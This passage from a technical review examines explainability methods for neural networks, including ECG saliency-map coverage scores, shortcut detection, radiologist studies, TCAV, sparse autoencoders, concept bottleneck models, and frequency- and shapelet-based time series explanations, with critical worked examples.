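| Atrioventricular block | PR interval, from the start of the P-wave to the start of the QRS complex | Lead I, or others with a clear P-wave | Longer than 200 milliseconds |
| Ischaemia (poor blood supply to the heart muscle) | ST segment, between the QRS complex and the T-wave | Mostly V1 to V6 | Raised or lowered |
| Right bundle branch block | QRS complex | V1, V2, V5, V6 | "M" shape in V1 and V2 |
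| Left bundle branch block | QRS complex | V1, V2, V5, V6 | Broad, notched peak in V5 and V6 |

Two cardiologists marked the relevant part on a standard heartbeat of 500 time steps. The researchers trained a separate network for each condition, took the recordings it had correctly classified as positive, and stretched or compressed two heartbeats from each to the standard length. They kept only positive attributions and added them up over all the heartbeats:

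coverage = attribution inside the marked part / all attribution

Pooling the heartbeats shows whether a pattern is systematic, which a single heatmap can't show. But the marked part is the same in all twelve leads, so a map gets full credit for highlighting the ST segment in a lead irrelevant to the diagnosis. The two bundle branch blocks also have identical marks, although they affect opposite sides of the heart.

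Because a random map also has some coverage, the researchers rescaled the results so that 0% is the score of a random map and 100% is perfect:

normalised coverage = (coverage − random coverage) / (100% − random coverage)

For ischaemia, the best method had a coverage of 63.8% and a random map had 38.1%, so the normalised coverage is 25.7 / 61.9, or about 41.5%. These are some of the results for the 13 methods:

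| Map | Atrioventricular block | Ischaemia | Right bundle branch block | Left bundle branch block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-ε with SIGN | 56.7 | 41.5 | 80.9 | 63.7 |
| Gradient × SIGN | 47.7 | 22.8 | 60.4 | 50.5 |
| Gradient × input | 34.7 | 15.5 | 85.4 | 79.0 |
| Gradient | 45.4 | −8.6 | 53.1 | 55.3 |
| Integrated gradients | −9.0 | −14.6 | 94.4 | 71.5 |
| LRP-ε | 24.9 | −54.0 | 95.6 | 91.0 |

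LRP-ε is the version of LRP that adds a small number to the denominator. Nine of the 13 methods did worse than a random map on at least one condition, usually ischaemia. Many methods multiply by the input or by its difference from a baseline, which favours tall waves. This works well for bundle branch blocks, whose signs are in the tall QRS complex, but not for ischaemic changes in the ST segment, where the signal is close to zero. SIGN replaces the input value with +1 or −1, so wave height no longer matters.

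For example, suppose the ST segment has a value of 0.05 and a gradient of 8, and the tall R-peak has a value of 1.5 and a gradient of 1. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives 0.4 for the ST segment and 1.5 for the R-peak, so the R-peak is brighter. Multiplying the gradient by the input's sign instead gives 8 and 1, so the ST segment is brighter.

Gumpfer and colleagues note that on the same recordings, LRP-ε put 4.6% of its attribution on the ST segment and the SIGN version put 63.8%. They argue that one network can't account for both figures, so the methods can't be equally good at tracking it. This doesn't follow, because the methods measure different things. In the example, the network is eight times as sensitive to the ST segment as to the R-peak, but the R-peak accounts for more of the difference from a flat line. The first map is unhelpful mainly because no cardiologist would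 compare a heartbeat with a flat line. With a normal heartbeat as the baseline, an R-peak of ordinary height would contribute nothing, and a raised ST segment would stand out.

The random scores are also puzzling. A random map should cover each part of the heartbeat in proportion to its length. The PR interval, ST segment and QRS complex don't overlap, so their random scores should total no more than 100%, but 34.0%, 38.1% and 31.9% add up to 104%. The marked regions may extend beyond the parts of the heartbeat they are named after. This affects the normalised scores, but not the contrast between 4.6% and 63.8%.

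A mismatch with the guidelines can mean that the network relies on a shortcut or that the saliency method favours tall waves, but it can also occur when neither is at fault. To tell whether a PR interval is too long, a network has to detect where it ends, and the QRS complex is the most obvious landmark. A faithful map could therefore highlight the QRS complex, which is outside the marked part. A mismatch shows only that something needs investigating. Gumpfer and colleagues state that they measured plausibility and did not test faithfulness, so their ranking shows which methods best match the guidelines on these networks.

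### Looking for a cue that nobody has named

If a map can reveal that a network relies on a hospital tag, it is useful mainly because it disagrees with experts. Adebayo and colleagues tested how well maps reveal such faults by training networks with known ones. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and altered the training images of one class by adding a hospital tag or stripes, or by blurring the background. To confirm that a network relied on the tag, they added it to images of other classes and counted how often the network's answer switched to the tag's class. They called a network faulty if this happened more than 85% of the time and normal if it happened less than 10% of the time.

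When an image contained the tag, the maps usually highlighted it for both the faulty and the normal networks. The researchers compared each map with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag. For gradient maps of the dog photographs, the average similarity was 0.71 for the faulty network and 0.76 for the normal one. This measure is crude, since a map gains similarity wherever both it and the ideal map are dark. But a bright tag on a heatmap is not enough to show that a network is faulty. The researchers knew which networks were faulty only because they had added the tag and observed the networks' answers.

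When an image didn't contain the tag, the maps had nothing to highlight, and the researchers found no reliable sign of the fault. Several methods produced rather different maps for faulty and normal networks, but an engineer with only one network can't make that comparison, and gradient maps often differ between networks anyway. The blurred background was hard to detect even for someone who knew about it, because it has no outline that a heatmap could highlight.

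In a further experiment, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, rated how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only some of them knew about the possible faults. These are the median ratings for the faulty classifiers:

| Explanation | Not told about the faults | Told about the faults |
|---|---|---|
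| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV, which tests for a named concept | 3 | 2 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations worked for people who didn't know what to look for. This seems slightly harsh, because ratings were a point lower with an explanation than without one, though a 3 is still not a rejection. Only people who both knew about the faults and used TCAV rejected the faulty classifiers, probably because TCAV lets people ask directly about the tag. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and proposes a different score, by which some explanations may detect unknown cues.

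Saliency maps have exposed real shortcuts when the cue was visible and an expert could recognise it. *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification* (Wollek, Graf and colleagues, 2023) reports that some maps highlighted a chest tube instead of the collapsed lung. Doctors insert these tubes to treat a pneumothorax, so a network that relies on them may recognise patients already being treated and miss those who most need a diagnosis. Two saliency methods showed the same pattern. Radiologists later said that using the maps had helped them understand this weakness.

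This is a useful discovery, and an ordinary accuracy score could easily have missed it. It also fits the findings of Adebayo and colleagues, because a chest tube is easy to see, has a name and was already a known problem for such networks. A network's reliance on a particular scanner's noise would be much harder to detect this way, because the noise covers the entire image.

### Do the maps help radiologists?

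Wollek and colleagues also tested whether the maps improved diagnosis. Three radiologists, two of them still in training, read 160 chest X-rays, 110 of which showed a pneumothorax. They assessed each X-ray with the network's prediction, then again after seeing a saliency map. Sensitivity, the share of pneumothoraces they found, rose from 64% to 65%. Specificity, the share of healthy cases they cleared, stayed at 84%.

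The improvement was five more correct answers out of 330. The radiologists always saw the map second, so a second look at the X-ray alone could have produced this improvement. Grad-CAM didn't improve their answers. With the other method, which combines attention and gradients across the layers of a transformer, they gave three more correct answers out of 135. Wollek and colleagues take this as encouragement for further research, but it is very weak evidence that the maps help.

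The results are more informative about over-reliance. When the network had correctly reported a pneumothorax, the radiologists found it in 162 of 210 readings, or 77%. We can infer from the remaining numbers that when the network had missed one, they found it in only 49 of 120 readings, or 41%. After seeing the maps, they found it in 51 of the 120, so the maps did very little to close the gap. Some of the cases the network missed were probably harder for everyone, and the study had no readings without the network's prediction, so we can't tell how much of the gap the network caused.

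Chapagai and colleagues cite a better-controlled study in which researchers randomly assigned clinicians to different conditions. Explanations did not offset the harm from a systematically biased model. Arun and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians did no better with saliency maps and predictions than with predictions alone. There is therefore little evidence that radiologists will use heatmaps to catch a network's mistakes.

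People may still like the maps. In the pneumothorax study, the radiologists rated 47% of the attention-based maps as useful, compared with 39% for Grad-CAM. The attention-based maps were also more faithful when tested by removing the highlighted patches, so in this case the radiologists preferred the more faithful maps.

However, the study also included artificial maps, which the researchers drew from the outlines of the collapsed lung without using the network. Where the network had correctly reported a pneumothorax, the radiologists rated these maps as useful 63% of the time, compared with 52% for the attention-based maps and 51% for Grad-CAM. The artificial maps received only 30 ratings, so the difference could be due to chance. But it makes sense that a radiologist looking for a collapsed lung would prefer a picture that marks it exactly. Arun and colleagues mention another case, in which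 eye specialists gave high ratings to guided backpropagation, the method whose crisp outlines barely changed when researchers reset the network.

Experts' preference for a display can show that they find it readable and are willing to use it. To show that they can also tell a true map from a false one, a study would have to include convincing false maps and check whether the experts reject them.

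## Naming what an image network uses

A heatmap over a photograph of the back of the eye can show where a network detected signs of disease. An eye specialist would also want to know what it detected there, such as a tiny bulge in a blood vessel or a scar from laser treatment. Naming that feature requires evidence that the name fits what the network detected and that the network's output depends on it.

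### A direction for a concept

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), the method that helped people reject faulty dog classifiers in the study by Adebayo and colleagues. The user chooses a concept, such as "striped", and a class, such as "zebra". The procedure then has five steps:

1. Collect images that show the concept and a set of random images. In one test, 30 images from a search engine were enough for each concept.
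2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations in one hidden layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The direction at right angles to its boundary is the concept activation vector, v.
4. For each image of a zebra, compute how fast the "zebra" score rises as the activations move along v. This is the gradient of the score with respect to the activations, multiplied by v entry by entry and summed.
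5. Report the share of zebra images for which the score rises.

Suppose the layer has two units, v is (0.6, 0.8) and there are four photographs of zebras:

| Photograph | Gradient | Calculation | Sensitivity to "striped" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 | 0.6 |
| 2 | (0, −1) | 0.6 × 0 − 0.8 × 1 | −0.8 |
| 3 | (−0.5, 1) | −0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | (1, −1) | 0.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 | −0.2 |

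Two of the four sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 2/4, or 0.5. The score doesn't depend on their size, so a sensitivity of 0.001 would count as much as one of 0.6.

This score means little until we know the score a meaningless direction would get. If someone used random images as the "concept", the classifier would still find a boundary and produce a vector. If that vector were (0.8, −0.6), the sensitivities would be 0.8, 0.6, −1.0 and 1.4, so the score would be 3/4, higher than for "striped". Random directions can even score 1, because images of the same class often have similar gradients. If all four gradients were (1, 1), the direction (0.8, −0.6) would give a sensitivity of 0.2 for every image and score 1, while the opposite direction would give −0.2 and score 0.

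Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with fresh random images, typically 500 times, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. The scores should be similar each time for a real concept but scatter for a meaningless direction. In one layer of a well-known image network, "dotted" had a high score for "zebra", but this test ruled it out.

A concept can pass the test while having hardly any effect. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, an average of 0.53 over 500 runs is more than three standard errors from 0.5. Every run also uses the same concept images, so repeating the test can't reveal a fault in them. Kim and colleagues made a vector for "CEO" and used it to sort photographs of stripes. The closest matches were pinstripes, so the "CEO" vector probably represents suits in part.

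### Does the network use the concept?

A network can contain information about a concept without using it. *Sparse Concept Channels in Frozen 3D CT Vision Encoders* (2026) shows that one network contains information about 18 findings on chest CT scans. Ten of its 1,152 activations were enough to rank scans by each finding about as well as all of them did (0.798 against 0.793, where 0.5 is chance). But a classifier built on those activations to predict something else might use none of that information.

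TCAV addresses this in its fourth step, which measures the effect on the class score. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, object that TCAV still shows only correlation. The objection seems half right. The fourth step does measure how the score responds when the activations change, but only for a very small change, and along a direction that may include suits as well as chief executives. The measured effect, like any gradient, can also be zero for a concept that has already pushed the score to its maximum.

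To test TCAV, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word written on each image, and varied how often the word was correct. They then measured how much each network relied on the picture by testing it on photographs without words. The TCAV scores closely followed these results. Fifty people who looked at saliency maps of two of the networks correctly judged whether the picture or the word was more important only 52% of the time, about the same as guessing.

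They also applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic eye disease. For the mildest stage, the network was sensitive to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a more severe stage, and it often graded mild cases as moderate. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give this sign less importance. A developer could explain the network's grading to her in her own terms, and she had a medical reason to disagree with it.

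### A heatmap for each internal feature

TCAV describes a whole class and doesn't show where a concept appears in one image. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) introduces concept relevance propagation, which locates concepts in a single image by separating an ordinary heatmap into parts. The method works like layer-wise relevance propagation, except that at a chosen hidden layer it keeps the relevance of one channel (a feature map) and sets the relevance of the others to zero. Repeating this for each channel gives a separate heatmap for each.

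In the toy spike detector, the ordinary map shows 5.0 for the middle sample. The separate maps split this into 6.0 through unit A, because the sample is a peak, and -1.0 through unit B, because the sample raises the signal's overall level.

To find out what a channel stands for, the software displays the images in which the channel was most relevant to the output, not those in which it was most active. For a photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, an ordinary heatmap mainly highlighted the head. Separate maps for individual channels linked the head to channels that Achtibat and colleagues called "red spot" and "black eyes", and the body to two channels for "dots". The single heatmap did not show that the dotted texture contributed most to the classification.

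Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that they chose these names from their own reading of the example images. The "red spot" channel also contributed at a red stripe in the tail, so "red" might be a better name. A channel can also respond to several unrelated things, and then no single name will fit.

### Rewriting activations as a few features

A sparse autoencoder tries to solve this by finding features that are easier to name than the network's own units. It is a second network that rewrites the activations x as a list of features f, usually longer than x but mostly zeros, and then reconstructs x from the list:

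f = max(0, Wₑ(x − c) + b)

x̂ = W_d f + c

Training adjusts the weights Wₑ and W_d and the constants b and c to reduce this quantity:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, and the second penalises the use of many features.

Suppose x is (1.2, 1.6), c is zero, and three features stand for the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can reconstruct x exactly with 1.2 of the first feature and 1.6 of the second, or with 2 of the third alone. The feature values add up to 2.8 in the first case and 2 in the second, so the penalty favours using only the third. The third feature has the same direction as the "striped" vector above and was found without collecting striped images, though a person still has to notice that it stands for stripes.

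Stevens and colleagues name a feature by looking at the images that activate it most, and then at similar images that shouldn't activate it. One feature in CLIP, a network trained on captioned images, responded to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the paving of Copacabana Beach, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. The closest feature in DINOv2, a network trained without text, also responded to the Brazilian pictures. However, the photographs that activated it most in a large collection showed lamps, so it would have been a mistake to name it "Brazil" from the Brazilian pictures alone.

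*Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) warns that the images that activate a feature most strongly may not reveal its meaning if the feature has no particular location in the image. In cancer tissue, a pattern may also depend on several features, so *SCALE* (2026) represents each pattern by a combination of them.

### Labels from a model and labels from pathologists

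An autoencoder can have thousands of features, so researchers often use another model to label them. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, trained autoencoders on two networks' activations for 909,873 CT and MRI images. A medical vision-language model described 100 features of each network, using the images that activated them most strongly and the accompanying data. A separate copy of the model, given the same images and five possible descriptions, ranked the right description first for 70 features of BiomedParse, a biomedical network, and 83 features of DINOv3, a general one. Guessing would get about 20 right for each network.

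This is decent evidence that the labels fit better than random alternatives, but those alternatives could be easy to reject, such as a description of a knee for pictures of an abdomen. The test also used the 100 features with the most consistent top images, and no radiologist checked the labels. Because the dataset excludes disease, the labels mostly name the type of scan, its plane and the part of the body, which a doctor already knows.

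The labelling model also has to be trained on data from the field. *Mammo-CLIP Dissect* (2025) raises the concern that ordinary CLIP was not trained on mammography reports, and studies a model trained on mammograms and their reports instead.

Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026), in *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*, took their names for features from pathologists. Gleason grading assigns areas of prostate cancer to patterns 3, 4 and 5, from least to most severe, by the shape of the glands. The researchers had 1,015 tissue samples, each with outlines by three pathologists. They used 812 of the samples to adjust an autoencoder so that small groups of its features predicted how many pathologists had marked each shape. This gave names to 69 of the autoencoder's 2,048 features, such as "cribriform glands", which look like a sieve.

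Some names fit much better than others. On samples held back from this training, all 16 features for well-formed glands were associated most strongly with those glands, and 20 of the 24 features for cribriform glands were associated most strongly with cribriform glands. But only one of the five features for comedonecrosis, an area of dead tissue inside a tumour, was associated most strongly with it.

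### Removing a feature

Researchers can test whether a network uses a feature by setting that feature to zero and running the rest of the network. The autoencoder's reconstruction errors would also affect the output, so Stevens and colleagues measure the error first and add it back after removing the feature. For instance, if the activation vector x is (1.3, 1.6) and the reconstruction is (1.2, 1.6), the error is (0.1, 0). Removing the only active feature then gives (0.1, 0), and any change in the output comes from that removal. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes two other controls, removing a random feature and reconstructing the activations without removing anything.

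Nakka (2025), in *Mammo-SAE*, tested a mammography network by removing features. Keeping only about ten of 16,384 features nearly preserved its accuracy in several cases, while removing more than ten sharply reduced it. Nakka chose these features for their high average activation, so removing them changes the activations greatly, whatever the features represent. One feature responded to the background in images with and without suspicious calcifications. Nakka takes this as evidence that the network relies partly on irrelevant cues, but it shows only that the feature is active. Removing that feature alone would better test whether the network relies on it.

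Zafeiriou and colleagues had a stronger control. Their grading network reads all 2,048 features, and they counted how many areas it assigned to each pattern before and after a removal. For comparison, they removed 20 random sets of unnamed features, equal in number and in how often they were active. These are the changes on 100 test slides:

| Pattern | Named features removed | Change in areas assigned to the pattern | Range for random sets |
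|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | −97.8% | −9.5% to +11.1% |
| 4 | 34 | −54.4% | −8.3% to +11.9% |
| 5 | 20 | −88.0% | −14.9% to +31.1% |

The random sets may have been less *strongly* active than the named ones, but this probably doesn't explain such large differences. The network clearly depends on these features. About half of the areas assigned to pattern 4 survived, so the names only partly explain that pattern.

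The test doesn't show whether the names are right. Removing the five comedonecrosis features eliminated 65% of the areas assigned to pattern 5, but most of those features also belong to the set for cords, another shape of tumour. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that 65% of the pattern 5 areas depended on dead tissue.

The autoencoder reduced accuracy only slightly. A network that used its features scored 0.728 for overlap with the reference areas, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.742 for one that used the original activations. On slides from another hospital, the network with the autoencoder's features did better on patterns 4 and 5.

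### Nameable features in untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) raised a more basic objection in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights and had another model label the features. In many settings, these labels scored about as well as labels for trained models. Heap and colleagues suggest that a random network may pass on structure already in the text. The random networks' features tended to respond to one or a few particular words, which makes them easy to name, while the trained networks' features became more abstract in later layers. A good average score for labels therefore doesn't show that a network has learned anything.

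Wesp and colleagues partly answer this for medical images. They included an untrained version of BiomedParse and measured how consistently each feature's top images showed the same organs. The best autoencoder for the untrained network scored 0.202, against 0.394 for the trained one and 0.714 for DINOv3. But the lowest score for the trained BiomedParse was 0.036, no better than for the untrained version, so the autoencoder's settings matter a lot. They left the untrained network out of the labelling test, the kind of test where Heap and colleagues found little difference between trained and untrained networks.

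Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. The partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on a test of editing the features. On artificial data with known features, three of four autoencoder designs found only 7–9% of the features, although they explained about 71% of the variation. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

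The prostate study addresses this better than an average score can, because it checks individual feature names against pathologists' outlines and tests individual predictions by removing features. It is still worth repeating with a partly random autoencoder, because adjusting the features to match the outlines might make them useful from almost any starting point.

Another problem is that autoencoders trained on the same data with different random starting weights learn different features, as *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports, so one autoencoder's list can't be a complete inventory of a network. Named groups may be more stable than single features, though. Zafeiriou and colleagues repeated the naming seven times, including three times with independently trained autoencoders. For five of the six shapes, the accuracy of the groups in locating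 their shape changed by less than 0.01. The exception was again comedonecrosis, for which accuracy ranged from 0.719 to 0.860.

### Predicting the names first

Developers can build concepts into a network instead of looking for them after training. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained networks that first predict named concepts from the image, then predict the answer from those concepts alone. For knee X-rays, the concepts include bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and the answer is the severity of arthritis. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image can correct that concept's value and get a new severity prediction. Simulated corrections of this kind substantially improved accuracy.

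They trained the two parts in three ways. In the independent version, the second part learns from the correct concept labels. In the sequential version, it learns from the finished first part's predictions. In the joint version, both parts learn together, so the first can adjust its concepts to improve the final answer. These are the errors on new images:

| Network | Arthritis grade (typical error) | Bird species (% wrong) | Knee concepts (typical error) | Bird concepts (% wrong) |
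|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0 | 0.529 | 3.4 |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3 | 0.527 | 3.4 |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9 | 0.543 | 3.1 |
| Ordinary | 0.441 | 17.5 | 0.680 | 9.3 |

Using the concepts did not reduce accuracy for knees, but it raised the error for birds by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. The last row also shows a limit of methods like TCAV. A linear classifier recovered the concepts from the ordinary network much less accurately, so the network may not have represented some of them.

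Labelling is the larger difficulty. The knee dataset has 36,369 entries with ten concepts each, or about 364,000 judgments. Radiologists already assess these concepts when they grade arthritis, but most fields have no such ready source of labels. The bird dataset has 112 attributes for each of 11,788 photographs, or 1.3 million labels. Rare concepts are another difficulty. *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2026) uses 11 concepts, and its network predicted rarer ones such as consolidation less well than common ones.

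Incorrect labels can also change what a concept means. The bird labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same labels by majority vote. If most crows in the data are labelled as having black wings, every crow gets that label, even in a photograph that hides its wings. A network could then recognise the crow by its beak and infer that its wings are black, although the explanation presents the black wings as a reason for identifying the bird as a crow.

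### Information that leaks through

A bottleneck can also carry information that its named concepts don't describe. The joint version passes on numerical scores rather than yes-or-no answers. Suppose it gives "bone spur" a score of 2.0 on most X-rays with a spur, and 2.1 if the image also has a certain hospital's tag. Both scores correspond to a probability of nearly 90%, so the radiologist sees the same concept, but the second part of the network can use the difference to detect the tag.

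The independent version addresses this best, because its second part learns only from correct labels and never learns to use such differences. However, it gets 24.0% of the bird answers wrong instead of 19.9%. The first part can still use the tag to predict a bone spur, so someone has to test what each concept responds to.

### Comparison with stored examples

Prototype models need far fewer labels. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced a network that compares parts of an image with prototypes, which are parts of training images that it has selected as typical of a class. It then adds up the evidence from these comparisons. The explanation for a bird could be that its head looks like the head in one stored photograph and its wing like the wing in another. Training requires only the name of the species. Chen and colleagues report accuracy comparable to that of a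 similar ordinary network and, when they combined several prototype models, to that of some of the best networks.

The comparison is part of the calculation, so the explanation doesn't come from a separate procedure. But the explanation contains no words. If one patch of blue wing matches another, the match could be due to the colour, the texture or the outline. *This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) therefore shows several patches for each prototype. If the patches share only their shade of blue, the viewer can reasonably conclude that the colour matters. Ma and colleagues report that accuracy remains comparable.

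The viewer still has to choose the word, as with the boat's mast, and the patches may share something that people don't notice. A developer could check the guess by changing the wing's colour and seeing whether the match weakens.

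## Naming what a time series model uses

Cardiologists describe a heartbeat by its waves and the delays between them, and engineers often describe a vibration by its frequency. A heatmap that scores single time steps can therefore be faithful to the network but still use the wrong unit of explanation.

### From time steps to frequencies

Suppose a model multiplies each of 64 samples by the matching value of a sine wave that repeats every 8 samples, and adds up the results:

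f(x) = Σ x(t) × sin(2πt/8), for t from 0 to 63

If the input is the same sine wave, each sample contributes sin²(2πt/8). The contributions repeat the pattern 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5. They sum to 4 per period and 32 over eight periods. A heatmap over time shows 16 identical peaks. Every score is correct, but a viewer has to work out from the spacing that the model responds to a wave with a period of 8.

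The Fourier transform rewrites a signal as a sum of waves of different frequencies. Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, use it to move the scores from time steps to frequencies. They put two extra layers in front of a trained network, one that converts the samples to frequencies and one that converts them back. The network receives the same samples as before, so its output doesn't change and nobody has to retrain it. But the software can now carry layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) one step further back, to the frequencies. It divides the relevance R of each sample n among the frequencies k:

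Rₖ = Σₙ (zₖₙ / xₙ) × Rₙ

Here zₖₙ is the part of sample n that frequency k supplies. In the example, one frequency supplies the whole signal, so it receives all 32. (Fourier software usually lists each frequency twice, as a mirrored pair, with 16 on each.)

Any model with an output of 32 would give this result, because the input contains no other frequency that could receive relevance. Adding a second sine wave, with a period of 16, makes the input more informative and does not change this model's output. The heatmap over time now has uneven peaks, some of 1.71 and others of 0.29, although the model treats every cycle alike. The frequency map still gives 32 to the period of 8 and gives 0 to the period of 16.

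The name "the model detects a period of 8" is still incomplete, because the output also depends on the wave's timing. If the original wave starts two samples earlier, its period is the same, but the positive and negative contributions cancel and the output falls from 32 to 0. Shifting the signal reveals this dependence on timing, which the frequency map of the original signal doesn't show.

Vielhaben and colleagues applied the method to a network that classified speakers as male or female from the raw waveform with 92% accuracy. The relevance over time was spread fairly evenly across the loud parts of a recording, which didn't explain how the network distinguished the voices. The relevance over frequencies was concentrated between 180 and 200 hertz and at the higher harmonics of that pitch. This is well inside the usual range for women's voices, so a phonetician would be able to name the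 feature and judge whether it makes sense. One could test the name by raising the pitch of a man's recording into that range and checking whether the network's classification changes.

### When the frequency changes over time

A Fourier transform of a whole recording doesn't show when each frequency occurs. The usual solution is to transform short windows one at a time, but shorter windows make it harder to tell close frequencies apart. At 8,000 samples a second, a window of 80 samples lasts a hundredth of a second and can only separate frequencies that are at least about 100 hertz apart, which is too coarse to tell a typical man's pitch from a typical woman's. A window of 800 samples can separate frequencies about 10 hertz apart, but it lasts a tenth of a second, so it shows less precisely when they occur.

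Wavelets are short waves that software stretches and shifts along the signal. Long wavelets measure low frequencies precisely, and short ones show exactly when a high frequency occurs. The simplest wavelet transform replaces two neighbouring readings with their average and half their difference (up to a constant). Suppose a patient's heart rate rises from 90 to 110 and a model outputs the rise, 20. Multiplying each reading by its gradient gives contributions of −90 and 110. In wavelet terms, the average of 100 contributes 0, and half the difference, 10, contributes 20. A nurse can use this second explanation, which attributes the whole output to the rise and none of it to the level.

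In *One Wave To Explain Them All*, Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues (2025) compute the gradient with respect to the wavelet values instead of the samples or pixels, and can then apply SmoothGrad or integrated gradients as usual. In a test on 400 environmental sounds, adding the highest-ranked wavelet values to an empty signal restored the prediction better than ordinary integrated gradients did (0.436 against 0.267), but deleting them damaged it much less (0.260 against 0.047, where lower is better). The researchers define faithfulness as the first score minus the second, which gives 0.176 for the wavelet version and 0.220 for the ordinary one. (The paper prints 0.264 for the latter, which doesn't match its own figures.) The comparison is rough, because deleting a tenth of the wavelet values doesn't remove the same sound as deleting a tenth of the ordinary inputs. But it gives no reason to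 think that wavelet maps of sounds are more faithful, although they may be easier to read.

*Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (Frehr, Pelayo and colleagues, 2026) extends virtual inspection layers to wavelets and compares them with the paper's own method, XACT. XACT learns a mask that keeps as few frequency or wavelet values as possible while preserving the network's prediction. On two real datasets, no method was best by every measure.

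XACT also penalises a mask for keeping values where the signal has little energy, because relevance in silent regions is hard to interpret. This makes the maps tidier, but they may not show that a network relied on an absence, such as a missing P-wave, which can indicate a heart rhythm disorder. LRP has the same weakness, since a frequency with zero amplitude always gets zero relevance.

In all these methods, researchers determine the terms of the explanation when they choose the transform. Those are domain terms only if the field already uses that transform. A phonetician can interpret "190 hertz", but most experts would find "scale 4, position 37" as unfamiliar as a sample number.

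### Explaining with shapes

Experts in many fields recognise events by their shape, regardless of frequency. A shapelet is a short curve that helps tell one class of time series from another. Researchers originally cut shapelets out of the training series, but newer methods learn them as typical patterns that need not occur exactly in any series.

*SHAPEX* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses shapelets to explain an already-trained network. It slides a small set of curves along the training series and adjusts them until they help predict the classes, closely resemble the stretches they match, and differ from each other. In a new series, it marks the stretches that match a curve well enough and computes a Shapley value for each stretch instead of each time step. To remove a stretch, it replaces the values with a straight line between the two ends, which avoids the sudden jumps that zeros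 would create.

Suppose the software marks a QRS complex and a T-wave, and the network's probability of an arrhythmia changes as follows:

| Stretches left in the signal | Probability |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 |
| QRS complex only | 0.5 |
| T-wave only | 0.2 |
| Both | 0.9 |

The QRS complex adds 0.4 if it comes first and 0.7 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.55. The T-wave adds 0.1 or 0.4, so its value is 0.25. The two values add up to the whole rise of 0.8.

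Huang and colleagues tested ShapeX on ECGs, treating the QRS complexes as the right answer. The area under the precision-recall curve was 0.723, compared with 0.660 for the next best method and 0.418 for integrated gradients. This test mainly measures plausibility. In a second test, which depends on the network's own output, the researchers altered the *least* important time steps first on 112 datasets from many fields. On average, the classifier's performance held up best with ShapeX's ranking. Cutting the series into equal pieces instead gave worse results on the two datasets where they tried it, so the boundaries of the shapes seem to matter.

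But the software learns its shapelets from the correct class labels, not from the network's predictions. The shapelets distinguish the classes in the data, and the software uses the network only to score them. If a network relied on a hum from the recorder, and no shapelet matched the hum, the explanation could not include it.

Huang and colleagues describe their explanations as causal with respect to the model's output, which is reasonable in that replacing a stretch of the series with a line does change the output. But the line removes the wave's height, width and shape all at once, so the test can't show which of them the network used. A shapelet also comes without a name, so a cardiologist has to recognise the curve as a QRS complex, much as the viewer of the boat had to recognise the mast.

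### Adding up an ECG heatmap

If a field has already named the parts of a signal, we can add up an ordinary heatmap's attributions within each part instead of learning new shapes. This works for methods whose attributions sum to the change in the output, such as integrated gradients, and for LRP when its rules conserve relevance. Vielhaben and colleagues rely on this conservation when they move relevance from time to frequency.

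Suppose a network's score for right bundle branch block is 3.0 higher for a patient's ECG than for the baseline, and only two of the twelve leads contribute. The invented totals could look like this:

| Lead | P-wave | QRS complex | ST segment | Rest of the heartbeat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| V6 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| Both | 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 3.0 |

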